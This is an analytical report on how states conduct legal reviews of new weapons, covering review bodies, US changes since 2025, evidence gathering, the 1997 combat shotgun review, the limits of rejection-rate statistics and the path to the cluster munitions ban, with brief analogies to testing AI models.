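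Committees have less of an advantage in expertise than it first seems. Jevglevskaja, reporting on the 2016 round table in Sanremo, notes that a committee may make it easier to involve all the relevant fields. But Britain's three lawyers also consult doctors, government scientists, environmental specialists and engineers. A committee guarantees that a doctor, say, takes part, while a single reviewer has to recognise a medical question and find someone to answer it. An experienced reviewer will usually do so, but someone new to a three-year posting may not, which makes the second signature on British reviews more valuable.

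McClelland also recommends that reviewers from the different services share an office, so that they treat new technologies consistently. Britain did this at Shrivenham. The American departments work separately and depend on lawyers sharing their opinions.

Specialist offices can still become bottlenecks. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them, and the weapon needs new software within hours. If the change substantially alters the weapon's intended use or expected effects, Army rules require a new review by the National Security Law Division. McKee and Colclough call this centralised process "a single point of failure" that cannot keep up.

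McKee and Colclough suggest letting lawyers in field units carry out preliminary reviews, delegating some categories of review to regional commands, or creating a board at headquarters that can put urgent cases first. The first two options would be faster but somewhat less independent, because a brigade's lawyer works for the commander who wants the modified weapon. They would reduce this problem by keeping final approval of preliminary reviews at a higher level. The board would avoid the problem but would probably save less time.

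Nobody in this debate offers figures for how long committees and single reviewers take, so the comparison rests on practitioners' experience. That experience suggests that a small permanent staff with a list of experts to call works better where products change quickly. A committee that met twice a year would miss many new AI models.

### American reviewers since 2025

The rules of the Army, Navy and Air Force assign weapons reviews to each service's Judge Advocate General. In early 2025 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the Army's and the Air Force's. The Navy's had retired a few weeks earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, though some accounts mention three firings. All three posts were then vacant.

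The lawyers who write the reviews work several levels below the removed officers, and none of the reports on the removals describes a weapons review that anyone stopped, reversed or hurried. The removals are more likely to affect what reviewers expect. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) recalls that Hegseth called the officers "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". US law forbids the Defense Department to interfere with the independent legal advice that a Judge Advocate General gives the head of a military department, and a board of officers must recommend candidates for the post. These protections did not keep the officers in their jobs, so a reviewer could reasonably fear that rejecting a weapon the secretary wants might put their own job at risk.

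On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered the departments to divide legal work more clearly between uniformed lawyers and general counsels. The memo, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), came from the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. It recommends giving the law of armed conflict to the Judge Advocates General, and acquisition and procurement law to the general counsels. The departments had 45 days to report and six months to carry out any changes.

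Hegseth did not mention weapons reviews in the memo, and they include work from both sides of its division between uniformed lawyers and general counsels. The reviews apply the law of armed conflict, but the Defense Department described them to SIPRI as one part of a larger acquisition process. The uniformed lawyers have the better claim, since service rules already give them most of this work and Hegseth told the departments to preserve these lawyers' statutory roles and independence. But department-wide policy has long had no requirement that a uniformed lawyer do the review, so a military department could move the work to its general counsel by changing its own rules.

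An unnamed legal insider told Defense One that the order was probably meant to shift decisions to general counsels, who as political appointees would be more responsive to the leadership. But Aaron Brynildson, a former military lawyer who now teaches law at the University of Mississippi, agreed with Hegseth that uniformed lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians, and hoped the change would bring military lawyers closer to commanders. Hegseth called the legal offices "bloated" and "duplicative" in a video reported by the Pentagon's news service (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*). In weapons review, though, duplication can be useful, because a second lawyer's opinion is one of the few checks on the first.

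Reviewers may also have less time. In 2025 the administration approved lending more than 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that by June 2026 senators were moving to investigate how the government had used about 600 of them as immigration judges and federal prosecutors. The number of uniformed lawyers had not fallen in the Air Force or Navy. In late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236, nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from about 1,000. But civilian staff had dropped from about 700 to about 550 in the Navy's legal corps and from 1,022 to 996 in the Air Force's. The Army gave Defense One no figures. Nobody has published how many of these people review weapons, so the effect on reviews is unknown.

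Senior departures continued in 2026. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reported that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was leaving nearly a year early, citing personal reasons.

The Air Force's new Judge Advocate General, Major General Christopher Eason, has withdrawn the office's earlier policy memoranda and opinions, which are up to 55 years old. *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026) includes two official explanations that are not quite consistent. The press office said that the opinions were no longer binding from 1 September 2026 but still had persuasive value. Under an internal message of 8 October, Air Force lawyers may not "cite, rely upon, or apply" them as precedent and may use them only for background and historical context.

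The change may not affect weapons reviews. People familiar with the opinions told Savage that the opinions were written to answer questions from lawyers in the field about matters such as promotions, discharges and complaints against commanders, and that nobody had treated them as binding on later cases. The Air Force did not say whether the withdrawn memoranda included any guidance on reviewing weapons.

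## How a weapon is reviewed, from request to legal advice

A weapons review usually begins when a procurement office tells a lawyer about a planned purchase. The lawyer collects technical and medical evidence, uses it to answer a short list of legal questions, and writes advice for the people deciding whether to buy. The British procedure, which the UK Ministry of Defence described in 2016, is among the easiest to follow because it ties each review to a decision about the purchase.

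### Who tells the reviewer

In Belgium, whoever runs a programme to study, develop or buy a weapon must notify the head of the ministry's legal department as soon as possible, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. In the Netherlands, the service that wants the weapon sends a request to the commission's secretary by email or internal memo. In Norway, the check comes later, when a project reaches the ministry for approval. Its papers must then show that someone has assessed the legal issues, unless the project obviously falls outside Article 36. US Defense Department policy does not specify who should ask for a review, or when, but no department may buy a weapon until the legal requirements are met.

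The Norwegian and American rules look harder to evade, because a missing review can hold up the purchase. A duty to notify works only if the people bound by it know about it. McClelland notes that project managers change posts every two or three years, and recommends advertising the requirement repeatedly and putting it in the standard procurement manuals.

The lawyer then decides whether the equipment needs a review. A new tactical radio or navigation unit may fall outside Article 36. When British lawyers decide that no review is needed, they record this in what they call a "non-review", which goes to the procurement team and into the government's files. They also consider whether the new item changes how a related system performs. A better navigation unit might be uncontroversial in itself, but if it changes what a missile can hit, the missile needs a new review.

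Unless a decision not to review a weapon is written down, the next lawyer in the post cannot tell whether the review was skipped deliberately or by oversight. Bodies that test AI models could keep the same kind of record for models they decide not to examine.

### Three decisions in a British purchase

British lawyers give advice at three points. The first is Initial Gate, when the ministry commits money to developing a capability. The second is Main Gate, when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon. The last review comes when the finished equipment enters service.

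The lawyer has more evidence at each stage. At Initial Gate the weapon may be little more than a concept, so the lawyer can rule out a design that a treaty bans and point out likely problems, but can seldom say much about wounds or accuracy. By Main Gate the lawyer should have a specific product and test results to review, and the ministry can still decide not to buy it. The review at entry into service covers the final version. McClelland considers tests of that version essential because they show whether the weapon performs as its designers predicted.

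McClelland wants written advice at each key decision, even if the advice has not changed, because officials may overlook advice that arrives at another time. Between the formal reviews, British lawyers stay in constant contact with procurement teams and ask for every relevant document as soon as it is available.

Other countries start the first review at slightly different points. Switzerland starts when officials draft the technical specifications, and can review the weapon again after choosing a model or manufacturer. New Zealand starts as soon as it is considering a weapon, a stage that includes trials.

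### What goes into the file

Germany has one of the more specific lists of documents for a review. Its steering group should receive a full technical description of the weapon, covering its intended use, actual effects, reliability and any remaining risks. Where relevant, it should also receive medical opinions on what the weapon does to the human body and a description of its effects on the natural environment. The ICRC would add the area the weapon covers, the expected size of wounds, the likely death rate and how long any environmental damage would last.

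The lawyer also needs evidence that the weapon is useful, because the law weighs injury against military advantage. McClelland takes this evidence from operational analysis, which compares the new weapon with the equipment it will replace in computer-simulated battles. The results are only as reliable as the model, which needs validated data and the current tactics of both sides.

Medical evidence is hardest to find for weapons that injure people in a new way, because doctors may never have treated such wounds. McClelland suggests looking elsewhere for evidence, since the military has probably studied how to protect its own troops from the effect, and another country may already have the technology and some data on it. New Zealand may also look at effects on particular groups, and gives the example of a less-lethal weapon that does not harm adults but might harm a foetus.

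American policy mostly lets each military department decide what goes in the file. The exception is non-lethal weapons, for which the department must supply data on human effects to support the legal review. These data matter because the case for a non-lethal weapon depends on the claim that it seldom kills.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most files start with the manufacturer's data. The Dutch commission may rely on a company's technical specifications, depending on the weapon and the commission's past experience with the company, but it never relies on the company's assurance that the product is legal. This distinction makes sense because a manufacturer can measure how far a shell throws its fragments, but the shell's legality depends on the buyer's treaties and how the buyer will use it.

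If the data are insufficient and the commission cannot run specialist tests itself, it can ask the service that will receive the weapon to test it, have the manufacturer run tests to the commission's requirements, or turn to a scientific body such as TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. TNO is the most independent of the three. The manufacturer is the least independent, though setting the requirements stops it from choosing only tests that make the weapon look good. At a minimum, staff check the company's data against open sources.

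The ballistics department of Belgium's Royal Military Academy tests non-lethal projectiles by firing them at substitutes for the human body and simulating the impact with numerical models. These studies allowed the Belgian commission to suggest lawful ways to use the weapons and recommend guidelines for users, including safe distances, in addition to finding the projectiles lawful.

Belgium may also use other states' test results, and the Netherlands may consider how a weapon performed when another country used it. Britain conducts its own legal review even when the seller's government has already reviewed the weapon.

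Few reviewers can get every test they want. The ICRC says they should have the power to order any test they need, but the Dutch seek extra tests only as time and money allow. In New Zealand, the team developing or buying the weapon is largely responsible for testing it, and the country does not seem to have national testing standards. McClelland suggests computer modelling where destructive tests would cost too much.

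States also disagree about whether the file should cover reliability. The Dutch usually leave it out because procurement staff already examine it to protect their own troops and a tight budget. The ICRC includes failure rates and the sensitivity of unexploded munitions. The ICRC's approach seems better, because a procurement officer may accept a failure rate that is tolerable for soldiers but leaves many unexploded shells for civilians to find.

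### The American test office since 2025

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets Pentagon policy on operational tests, which test weapons under realistic conditions. It also approves the test plans for major programmes. The military departments' own agencies run the tests.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 people to 46 (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He called some of its functions redundant and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025). The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in staff expertise, according to a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops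 at Risk*).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

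GAO was studying tests, so any effect on legal reviews is an inference. Hegseth's order concerned the central testing office, DOT&E, and the services' own test agencies should still be able to give lawyers results. But fewer people outside the services now check whether the tests were realistic. This matters most when lawyers judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate, which depends partly on its accuracy and failure rate in field conditions, and little when the only question is whether a treaty bans the weapon. The risk is probably greatest for classified and accelerated programmes, because GAO asked whether explicit requirements were needed to ensure that DOT&E oversees them.

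In the US government's view, the cuts do not breach any legal duty. The Defense Department told SIPRI in 2017 that it tests weapons as prudent military practice, and generally not because international law requires it.

By August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), which also cited a news report of an 80% cut to the testing office's budget. The removal may also affect foreign reviewers, since a country buying an American weapon could have used the reports to check the seller's claims.

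### The legal questions

American reviewers generally ask three questions about a weapon:

- Is its intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury?
- Is it inherently indiscriminate?
- Does it belong to a class of weapons that the law specifically prohibits?

The ICRC advises reviewers to check specific prohibitions first and turn to the general rules only if none applies. This saves work, because nobody needs to study the wounds from a weapon that a treaty already bans. If no rule covers a weapon, the ICRC advises reviewers to consider the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase from a treaty provision called the Martens clause.

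An injury is superfluous if it exceeds what the military purpose requires. McClelland considers both the nature of the suffering and how many people the weapon would injure. Lawyers often pair "superfluous injury" with "unnecessary suffering", which comes from an English translation of the same French treaty text.

A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if forces cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The accuracy required depends on the type of weapon. McClelland points out that nobody can expect an artillery shell to be as precise as a sniper's bullet. Commanders are responsible for judging whether a particular attack is lawful, once they know the facts of the operation.

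Specific prohibitions cover weapons such as poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind. If none applies and the weapon passes the other two tests, the American lawyer considers whether special restrictions govern that type of weapon, as they do for mines.

Many countries ask more than this. Britain considers any applicable human rights law, which American reviewers usually leave out. Norway considers rules that it expects to bind it soon, so that it doesn't buy a weapon it will have to give up. Germany asks whether its forces could use the weapon lawfully in enough realistic situations. This question is useful for weapons that are legal in theory but would seldom be legal in practice.

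### The combat shotgun review of 1997

The United States classifies its weapons reviews, but W. Hays Parks published several as memoranda of law in *The Army Lawyer*. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare* lists some of them, including those on the combat shotgun and on open-tip sniper ammunition.

In September 1996 the Marine Corps asked military lawyers for a joint review of a new semi-automatic shotgun, which would replace the pump-action guns of all the services. Parks completed the Army's review a little over four months later, on 24 January 1997. The gun's main ammunition against people was a cartridge with nine lead pellets, with a required maximum effective range of 40 metres.

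The shotgun raised a question of superfluous injury because it can hit one person with several pellets at once. Germany had protested against American shotguns on this ground in September 1918 and threatened to execute prisoners caught with them. The Army's acting Judge Advocate General answered that the pellets were comparable to shrapnel or machine-gun fire, and the US government rejected the protest.

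Parks took a fresh look at the question. As evidence of military need, the review cites British experience in Malaya, where a shotgun was more likely than any other weapon to hit a man-sized target within about 27 metres, and roughly twice as likely as a rifle. To weigh the injuries against that need, Parks compared the shotgun with weapons that states already accepted. A Claymore mine throws 760 steel balls, and in May 1996 a treaty conference that included Germany had adopted rules allowing its use. Parks concluded that multiple wounds are common in battle and do not make a weapon unlawful.

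This reasoning favours approval, because almost any firearm seems moderate compared with a Claymore, and Parks counted injury as superfluous only if it was clearly disproportionate to the weapon's purpose. A stricter reviewer could have asked whether another weapon would serve the same purpose with less injury, though at close range the shotgun would probably have passed that test too.

Parks did not treat indiscriminate effect as a separate issue, presumably because soldiers aim a shotgun at someone nearby. He did note that the pellets are less likely than rifle bullets to pass through a wall and hit a civilian behind it.

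In the open-tip review, Parks argued that more accurate ammunition reduces the danger to civilians, and cited figures from the Vietnam War. American snipers had fired 1.3 rounds for each confirmed kill, while American forces overall had fired 200,000 rounds for each enemy soldier killed. That difference has more to do with snipers than with their ammunition. Better evidence is that the Army tried closing the tip of the bullet to avoid legal doubts and found the closed-tip version less accurate.

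The shotgun might have fallen under a specific prohibition, an 1899 declaration against bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". The United States is not a party to the declaration but follows it as far as it serves the ban on superfluous injury. Under an Army legal opinion from January 1961, a shotgun's legality depended on the shot. Parks found that the pellets contained 2% to 4% antimony, which hardens lead, and that in tests they deformed only mildly at close range.

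Germany's 1992 military manual said that the prohibition applied to shotguns. Parks corresponded with the manual's author and concluded that the author had misunderstood an old US Army pamphlet. Lawyers for the other services, the Defense Department and the State Department then agreed that the gun and its pellets were lawful. Parks left solid slugs, which the same gun could fire, for a separate review.

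Parks cited no test run specially for the review. He could rely on military history, earlier legal opinions and existing wound research because armies had used the weapon for more than two centuries. Those sources would not have been enough for a weapon that injures people in a new way.

The open-tip case also shows that a manufacturer's description can make a product look less lawful than it is. Sierra called its MatchKing bullet a "hollow point", a name that suggests the expanding bullets banned in 1899. In Small Arms Defense Journal, Parks recalled finding that the bullet's opening was extremely small and that it lacked the cuts that help hunting bullets expand. The first review approved the bullet for shooting competitions and suggested that a request to use it in combat would probably succeed. Parks (2012) argued in *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition* that a bullet's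 legality depends on its purpose and its effect in the body, not its appearance.

### Why numerical limits on injury failed

In the late 1990s the ICRC tried to make the test for superfluous injury more objective. Its SIrUS project, named after the words "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", grew out of a medical symposium in Montreux in 1996. The project team used data from ICRC hospitals and concentrated on effects that follow from a weapon's design, which a reviewer can foresee. They proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design leads to any of the following:

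- a specific disease, abnormal physical or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement
- a death rate above 25% in the field or above 5% in hospital
- grade 3 wounds on the Red Cross scale
- effects for which there is no well-recognised and proven treatment

Government experts met in Switzerland in January 2001 and criticised the proposal. Some doubted the data behind the wound scale. McClelland reports that the more serious objection was that the criteria measured injury but left out military necessity, although the law requires weighing one against the other.

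Suppose one weapon kills 30% of the people it hits but is the only practical way to stop an attack, while another kills 20% and has no advantage over a weapon that kills 10%. The SIrUS death-rate limit would rule out the first and allow the second, although the law might well do the opposite.

The legal objection is convincing, but McClelland credits the project with drawing attention back to weapons reviews and scientific evidence. The ICRC's 2006 guide includes many of the same factors without the project's numbers. It tells reviewers to weigh the weapon's military purpose against death rates in the field and in hospital, disfigurement specific to the weapon's design, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the wounds.

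AI testers could face the same difficulty if governments banned the release of any model that scored above a set threshold on a test. A score can measure what a model can do, but whether to release it may also depend on its benefits and the developer's safeguards. A fixed threshold would work better as a trigger for closer examination than as an automatic ban.

### The draft and the final advice

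In Britain, the procurement team and the contributing experts check the facts in the draft, and then a second lawyer reviews and signs it. McClelland recommends that the lawyer and the scientists meet, since each may misread the other's jargon.

British legal advice lists its supporting documents in footnotes, including live-firing results and computer models. The footnotes help the second lawyer trace conclusions to their evidence. They also help whoever reviews an upgraded version of the weapon years later see which tests no longer apply.

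Germany's defence ministry says that the law alone settles only a few cases, such as when a weapon is absolutely banned. In most other cases, the review either provides criteria for officials who must also consider politics, military need and cost, or becomes the basis for rules on using the weapon.

### Urgent purchases and repeat reviews

Forces at war sometimes need a weapon within weeks. Dutch services can ask for a fast-track review if they give good enough reasons, and New Zealand has a similar option. The United States has a faster purchasing process for urgent needs that it can meet in under two years, but weapons bought this way still need a legal review, which has no separate fast track.

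When British lawyers give urgent advice orally and write it up later, they answer the same legal questions with less evidence. The ministry's description gives no deadline for the written version, so troops could be using the weapon before anyone has recorded what the advice relied on.

Most countries review a weapon again when it changes. Britain does so after any change in use or capability. Switzerland does so if a modification alters the weapon's performance or intended use, while in the United States it depends on how extensive the change is. The American rule makes it easier to treat each upgrade in a series as too minor to review, even if together they produce a different weapon.

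Norway reviews existing weapons where necessary when it accepts new international obligations. The ICRC also calls for a new review when evidence emerges about how a weapon performs or what it does to people, even if the weapon has already been bought.

These rules depend on someone noticing the change and telling the lawyer, which is less likely once the procurement team has moved on to other projects. The Dutch commission can avoid this problem by making its approval conditional on another review after a set period. Governments could attach the same condition to an AI assessment, which would require them to re-examine the model after that period even if its developer had reported no changes.

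## How often reviews reject a weapon

No government seems to publish the share of new weapons that its reviewers reject. A few have remarked on how their reviews usually end, but none of these remarks includes both the number of weapons examined and the number rejected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a typical reviewing body rejects one weapon in ten or one in a thousand.

Surveys of the reviewing states do not show how often reviews reject a weapon. The 2002 survey by Daoust and colleagues covers only procedure, and Boulanin and Verbruggen mention results only in passing.

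| Country | Date of account | What it discloses about results | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2017 | "Only very few" weapons approved without conditions | Not given |
| Sweden | 2017 | Projects are either approved or not | Two or three a year, with no breakdown |
| Germany | 2017 | Law alone settles a small number of cases | Not given |
| Australia | 2002 | A negative finding would prevent the purchase | Not given |
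| United States | 2002 | No purchase without a satisfactory review | Not given |
| United Kingdom | Undated | Every weapon entering service since 1999 has had a review | Not given |

The American and Australian entries come from Daoust and colleagues. The British entry is a minister's answer to Parliament, quoted by the campaign group Article 36. The same minister also had to apologise for telling MPs about a review of depleted-uranium ammunition that never took place. The other entries come from Boulanin and Verbruggen.

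Some governments could not calculate a long-run rejection rate even for their own use. New Zealand told Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017 that it had started keeping an internal record of reviews only within the previous decade, and Switzerland did not review weapons systematically before 2007. Australia is better placed. Its defence lawyers were already keeping a comprehensive record in 2002 because they found past reviews useful when conducting new ones.

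A published rate would also leave out some of the most disputed weapons, because reviewers never see them. Britain's reservation keeps nuclear weapons outside the Protocol's new rules, and Germany holds that those rules apply only to conventional weapons. More than 1,800 weapons and systems in the British inventory entered service before the duty to review took effect there. As of 2002, Sweden's delegation did not examine weapons that Swedish companies made only for export; those went to a different agency.

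### Five possible results

A review can end in approval, conditional approval, a redesign, a withdrawn request or a formal rejection. Only formal rejections would count towards a rejection rate, although conditional approvals, redesigns and withdrawn requests can also keep an unlawful weapon, or an unlawful use of one, off the battlefield.

In the Netherlands, nearly every weapons review opinion includes some condition or restriction. This could mean that Dutch reviewers examine each weapon closely, or that they attach conditions where a stricter body would refuse approval. The Dutch account does not distinguish routine precautions, such as a minimum firing distance, from restrictions that come close to a partial rejection, such as a ban on using a weapon anywhere near a town. Some conditions may reflect policy or publicity concerns and have little to do with the law.

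When Belgium's commission finds that a particular use of a weapon would be unlawful, it records this in its advice and recommends written doctrine and training to prevent that use. The same weapon can be unlawful in war and lawful in police work, so the commission may in effect reject a weapon for one purpose and approve it for another.

Redesigns are harder to trace. If Sweden's delegation persuades an agency to change an unlawful project and then approves the new version, a count of final decisions would show only an approval, even though the review had worked as intended.

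Withdrawals affect the rejection figures most. The Dutch ministry told Boulanin and Verbruggen that reviewers communicate negative decisions early, so that the service requesting a weapon can withdraw its request or propose a different weapon or type of ammunition. A service that knows it will be refused has little reason to wait for the formal decision, so the Netherlands might have very few formal rejections however strict its reviewers are.

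Formal rejections are not always final. In the United States, as of 2002, a programme manager could ask for another legal review based on new information, and in Australia officials could seek further advice. American lawyers could also delay a purchase because they had inadequate information about a weapon, without finding against it. A review could also lead to the removal of a weapon already in stock.

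Reviewers have limited grounds for rejecting a weapon outright, since most weapons have some lawful use. It is also hard to tell how far a legal review caused a weapon to be dropped. Where the law alone does not settle a case, as in most German reviews, officials may drop a weapon with a doubtful legal assessment partly because they were already worried about its price.

### Two reviewers with the same rejection rate

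The formal rejection rate is a poor measure of the quality of weapons reviews. Suppose two countries each review 100 proposed weapons, 10 of which are unlawful. One country has a strict reviewer, who spots all 10 and warns the armed services early. The services withdraw nine of them, and the reviewer formally rejects the tenth. The other country has a lax reviewer, who gives no early warnings, also formally rejects one unlawful weapon, and approves the other nine.

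| | Strict reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Unlawful proposals | 10 | 10 |
| Withdrawn after a warning | 9 | 0 |
| Formal decisions | 91 | 100 |
| Formal rejections | 1 | 1 |
| Formal rejection rate | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Unlawful weapons approved | 0 | 9 |

The rates are almost identical, but one country has no unlawful new weapons and the other has nine.

Better records would distinguish the strict reviewer from the lax one. If each country logged every proposal from the first contact with a lawyer, including any warning and the reason for any withdrawal, it would be clear that the strict reviewer had stopped 10% of proposals and the lax one 1%. The reasons matter because armed services also drop projects that are late or too expensive. For redesigned weapons, the log would need both the original and final specifications. A short note on each abandoned proposal,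 like Britain's "non-reviews", would be a small addition to the records.

Even a complete log would not show how strict a reviewer is, because nobody knows in advance how many proposals are unlawful. A third country might have careful designers who propose only one unlawful weapon in 100. If no proposals were withdrawn and the reviewer made no mistakes, a strict reviewer there would reject only that one and have the same 1% rejection rate as the lax reviewer.

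The only way to tell these two apart is to recheck the weapons that passed. In the example, the lax reviewer approved 99 weapons, nine of them wrongly. If a second lawyer reread 30 of those approvals, chosen at random, there would be about a 97% chance that the sample included at least one of the nine. The second lawyer would need to be competent, independent of the first, and able to see the same evidence, but rereading 30 approvals is much less work than repeating every review.

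A count of AI models that a government had blocked or delayed would have the same weakness as a count of rejected weapons, because it could leave out models that developers fixed after an early warning from testers.

### Fifty reviews without a rejection

A small number of reviews also makes the rejection rate hard to estimate. If a country has completed 50 reviews and never formally rejected a weapon, its true rejection rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, each review would have a 94% chance of ending without a rejection, and the chance of 50 such results in a row would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. Statisticians conventionally rule out a rate if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so 50 reviews without a rejection rule out rates above roughly 6% but not lower ones. At a true rate of 3%, for example, such a run would occur about one time in five.

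A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of reviews, which gives 6% for 50 reviews and 1% for 300. At two or three reviews a year, Sweden's delegation would need 17 to 25 years to complete 50 reviews and at least a century to complete 300.

The calculation assumes that every review has the same chance of ending in rejection and that the results do not affect one another. Neither assumption is quite true. Several reviews may concern successive versions of one missile, and a service whose proposal was rejected will probably avoid making a similar one. Fifty real reviews therefore tend to contain less information than the calculation assumes.

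Combining several countries' figures would give a larger sample, but the countries would first have to agree on what to count. A withdrawn request in the Netherlands, a redesign in Sweden and a delayed purchase in the United States might all be responses to the same legal defect, and none of them is a formal rejection.

### Cluster munitions

Without usable rejection rates, the best test of whether reviews stop weapons is what happened to particular weapons, such as cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells or rockets that release smaller explosives, called submunitions. They date from the Second World War, and forces used them in the early phases of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022). They endanger civilians because the submunitions scatter over a wide area and those that fail to explode can kill people years later.

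For many years the British government said it had "carefully weighed" the military usefulness of these weapons against the risk to civilians. *Out of Balance* (Rappert 2005) found that the government could not point to any data it had gathered on the harm the weapons did. The campaign group Article 36 later called the weighing a sham. Rappert's publisher, Landmine Action, was also a campaign group, but the government could have answered the charge by producing the data.

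This counts heavily against the government's claim but less so against Article 36 reviews. The 1,800 weapons and systems exempt from review in Britain probably included its older cluster bombs. If so, no lawyer had to put the weighing in writing.

The US Defense Department did not regard cluster munitions as unlawful, and its policy described them as legitimate weapons that can cause less incidental damage than a single large warhead. But it accepted that unexploded submunitions endangered civilians, and in 2008 it decided that after 2018 its forces would use only types that left no more than 1% unexploded. The Pentagon later postponed the planned ban indefinitely, according to a CBS News report summarised by OODA Loop. Because the limit was a policy and did not rest on a finding that the older types were illegal, officials could drop it without changing any legal opinion.

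Sweden is the more interesting case because an independent delegation has reviewed its weapons since 1974. Sweden also had a cluster weapon, Bombkapsel 90. *Sveriges tillträde till konventionen om klusterammunition* (Utrikesdepartementet, 2010), a Swedish foreign ministry memorandum, treats scrapping this weapon as a consequence of joining the new treaty against cluster munitions. Whatever the delegation had concluded about Bombkapsel 90, the weapon was still in the Swedish arsenal in 2010, 36 years after the delegation began work.

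The treaty had a much greater effect. According to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, Sweden ratified it in April 2012 and by April 2015 had destroyed its stockpile of 370 cluster munitions and 20,595 submunitions, except for 125 submunitions kept for training and research. The foreign ministry's memorandum also proposed up to four years in prison for unlawful dealings with cluster munitions, and up to life for the most serious offences.

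### How the ban came about

The objections to cluster munitions changed over time. When diplomats proposed controls in the 1970s, they were mainly concerned with the wounds that fragments caused soldiers. *The roles of civil society in the development of standards* (Rappert, Moyes and colleagues, 2012) points out that by the time of the ban, this concern had almost disappeared and the argument was about civilians. A lawyer who examined such a weapon for superfluous injury in the 1970s might have done a competent review and still missed the problem that led to the ban.

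Governments first tried to act on cluster munitions through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In November 2006 about 30 states backed an appeal, coordinated by Sweden, for international rules. When the parties could not agree on a clear mandate for talks, Norway moved the issue to a separate process. Forty-nine countries met in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them committed to negotiating a ban by the end of 2008. A conference in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. A coalition of around 400 organisations in some 100 countries campaigned for the ban throughout.

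Campaigners also produced some of the technical evidence. One proposal in the talks was to exempt submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism, on the grounds that few of them would remain unexploded. In 2007 the charity Norwegian People's Aid and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment published a study of how reliable one such submunition, the M85, was in the field. Rappert and colleagues credit the study with helping policymakers settle the question. The research establishment also has a seat on Norway's weapons review committee. The Norwegian state already had the expertise, and the negotiations gave it a reason to use it on this question.

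The negotiators also shifted the burden of proof. In a weapons review, the lawyer has to find a rule that the weapon breaks, but in the Oslo talks, states that wanted to keep a type of munition had to argue for an exemption. The final text exempts a munition only if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can both self-destruct and self-deactivate electronically. In the Swedish foreign ministry's view, this definition bans every type that had caused unacceptable harm to civilians in war.

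A single government's reviewers could not have achieved the same result because, as Daoust and colleagues note, one state's finding that a weapon is unlawful does not bind any other. A treaty binds every state that joins it and also makes the reviewer's job easier. Norway now gives the ban on cluster munitions as an example of a specific prohibition that its reviewers check for, and New Zealand's reviewers apply the 2008 convention. In those countries, a proposal for a typical cluster bomb should fail at the first legal question, before reviewers consider the risk to civilians.

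The treaty has also had some influence on states outside it, though less reliably. World Politics Review reported that the United States, which has not signed the treaty, largely stopped using cluster munitions after 2008 because they had become stigmatised. But in 2023 the United States began sending them to Ukraine.

States can also leave the treaty. In 2026 a member of the Swedish parliament asked whether the government would take steps to leave to make the country's defence more flexible, according to Utrikesdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2025/26:987 av Markus Wiechel (SD) Ottawafördraget* (2026). If a country left, its reviewers would have to rely on the general rules, under which cluster munitions had survived for decades.

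### Why reviewers missed the harm

Cluster munitions fit a pattern that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Controls on a technology are easy to introduce early, when there is little evidence of harm to justify them. By the time the evidence arrives, people and organisations have invested money, training and careers in the technology, so controls are hard to introduce. Rappert and colleagues apply this to weapons and observe that data on cluster munitions had an effect only after armies had used them widely and many civilians had died.

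A weapons review takes place early, so it is good at catching defects visible in the design but often misses those that appear only in use. For example, the number of submunitions that fail to explode depends on soft ground, vegetation, age and handling as well as the fuse. Dutch reviews usually leave out reliability, but New Zealand expects technical measures to minimise explosive remnants when it vets munitions.

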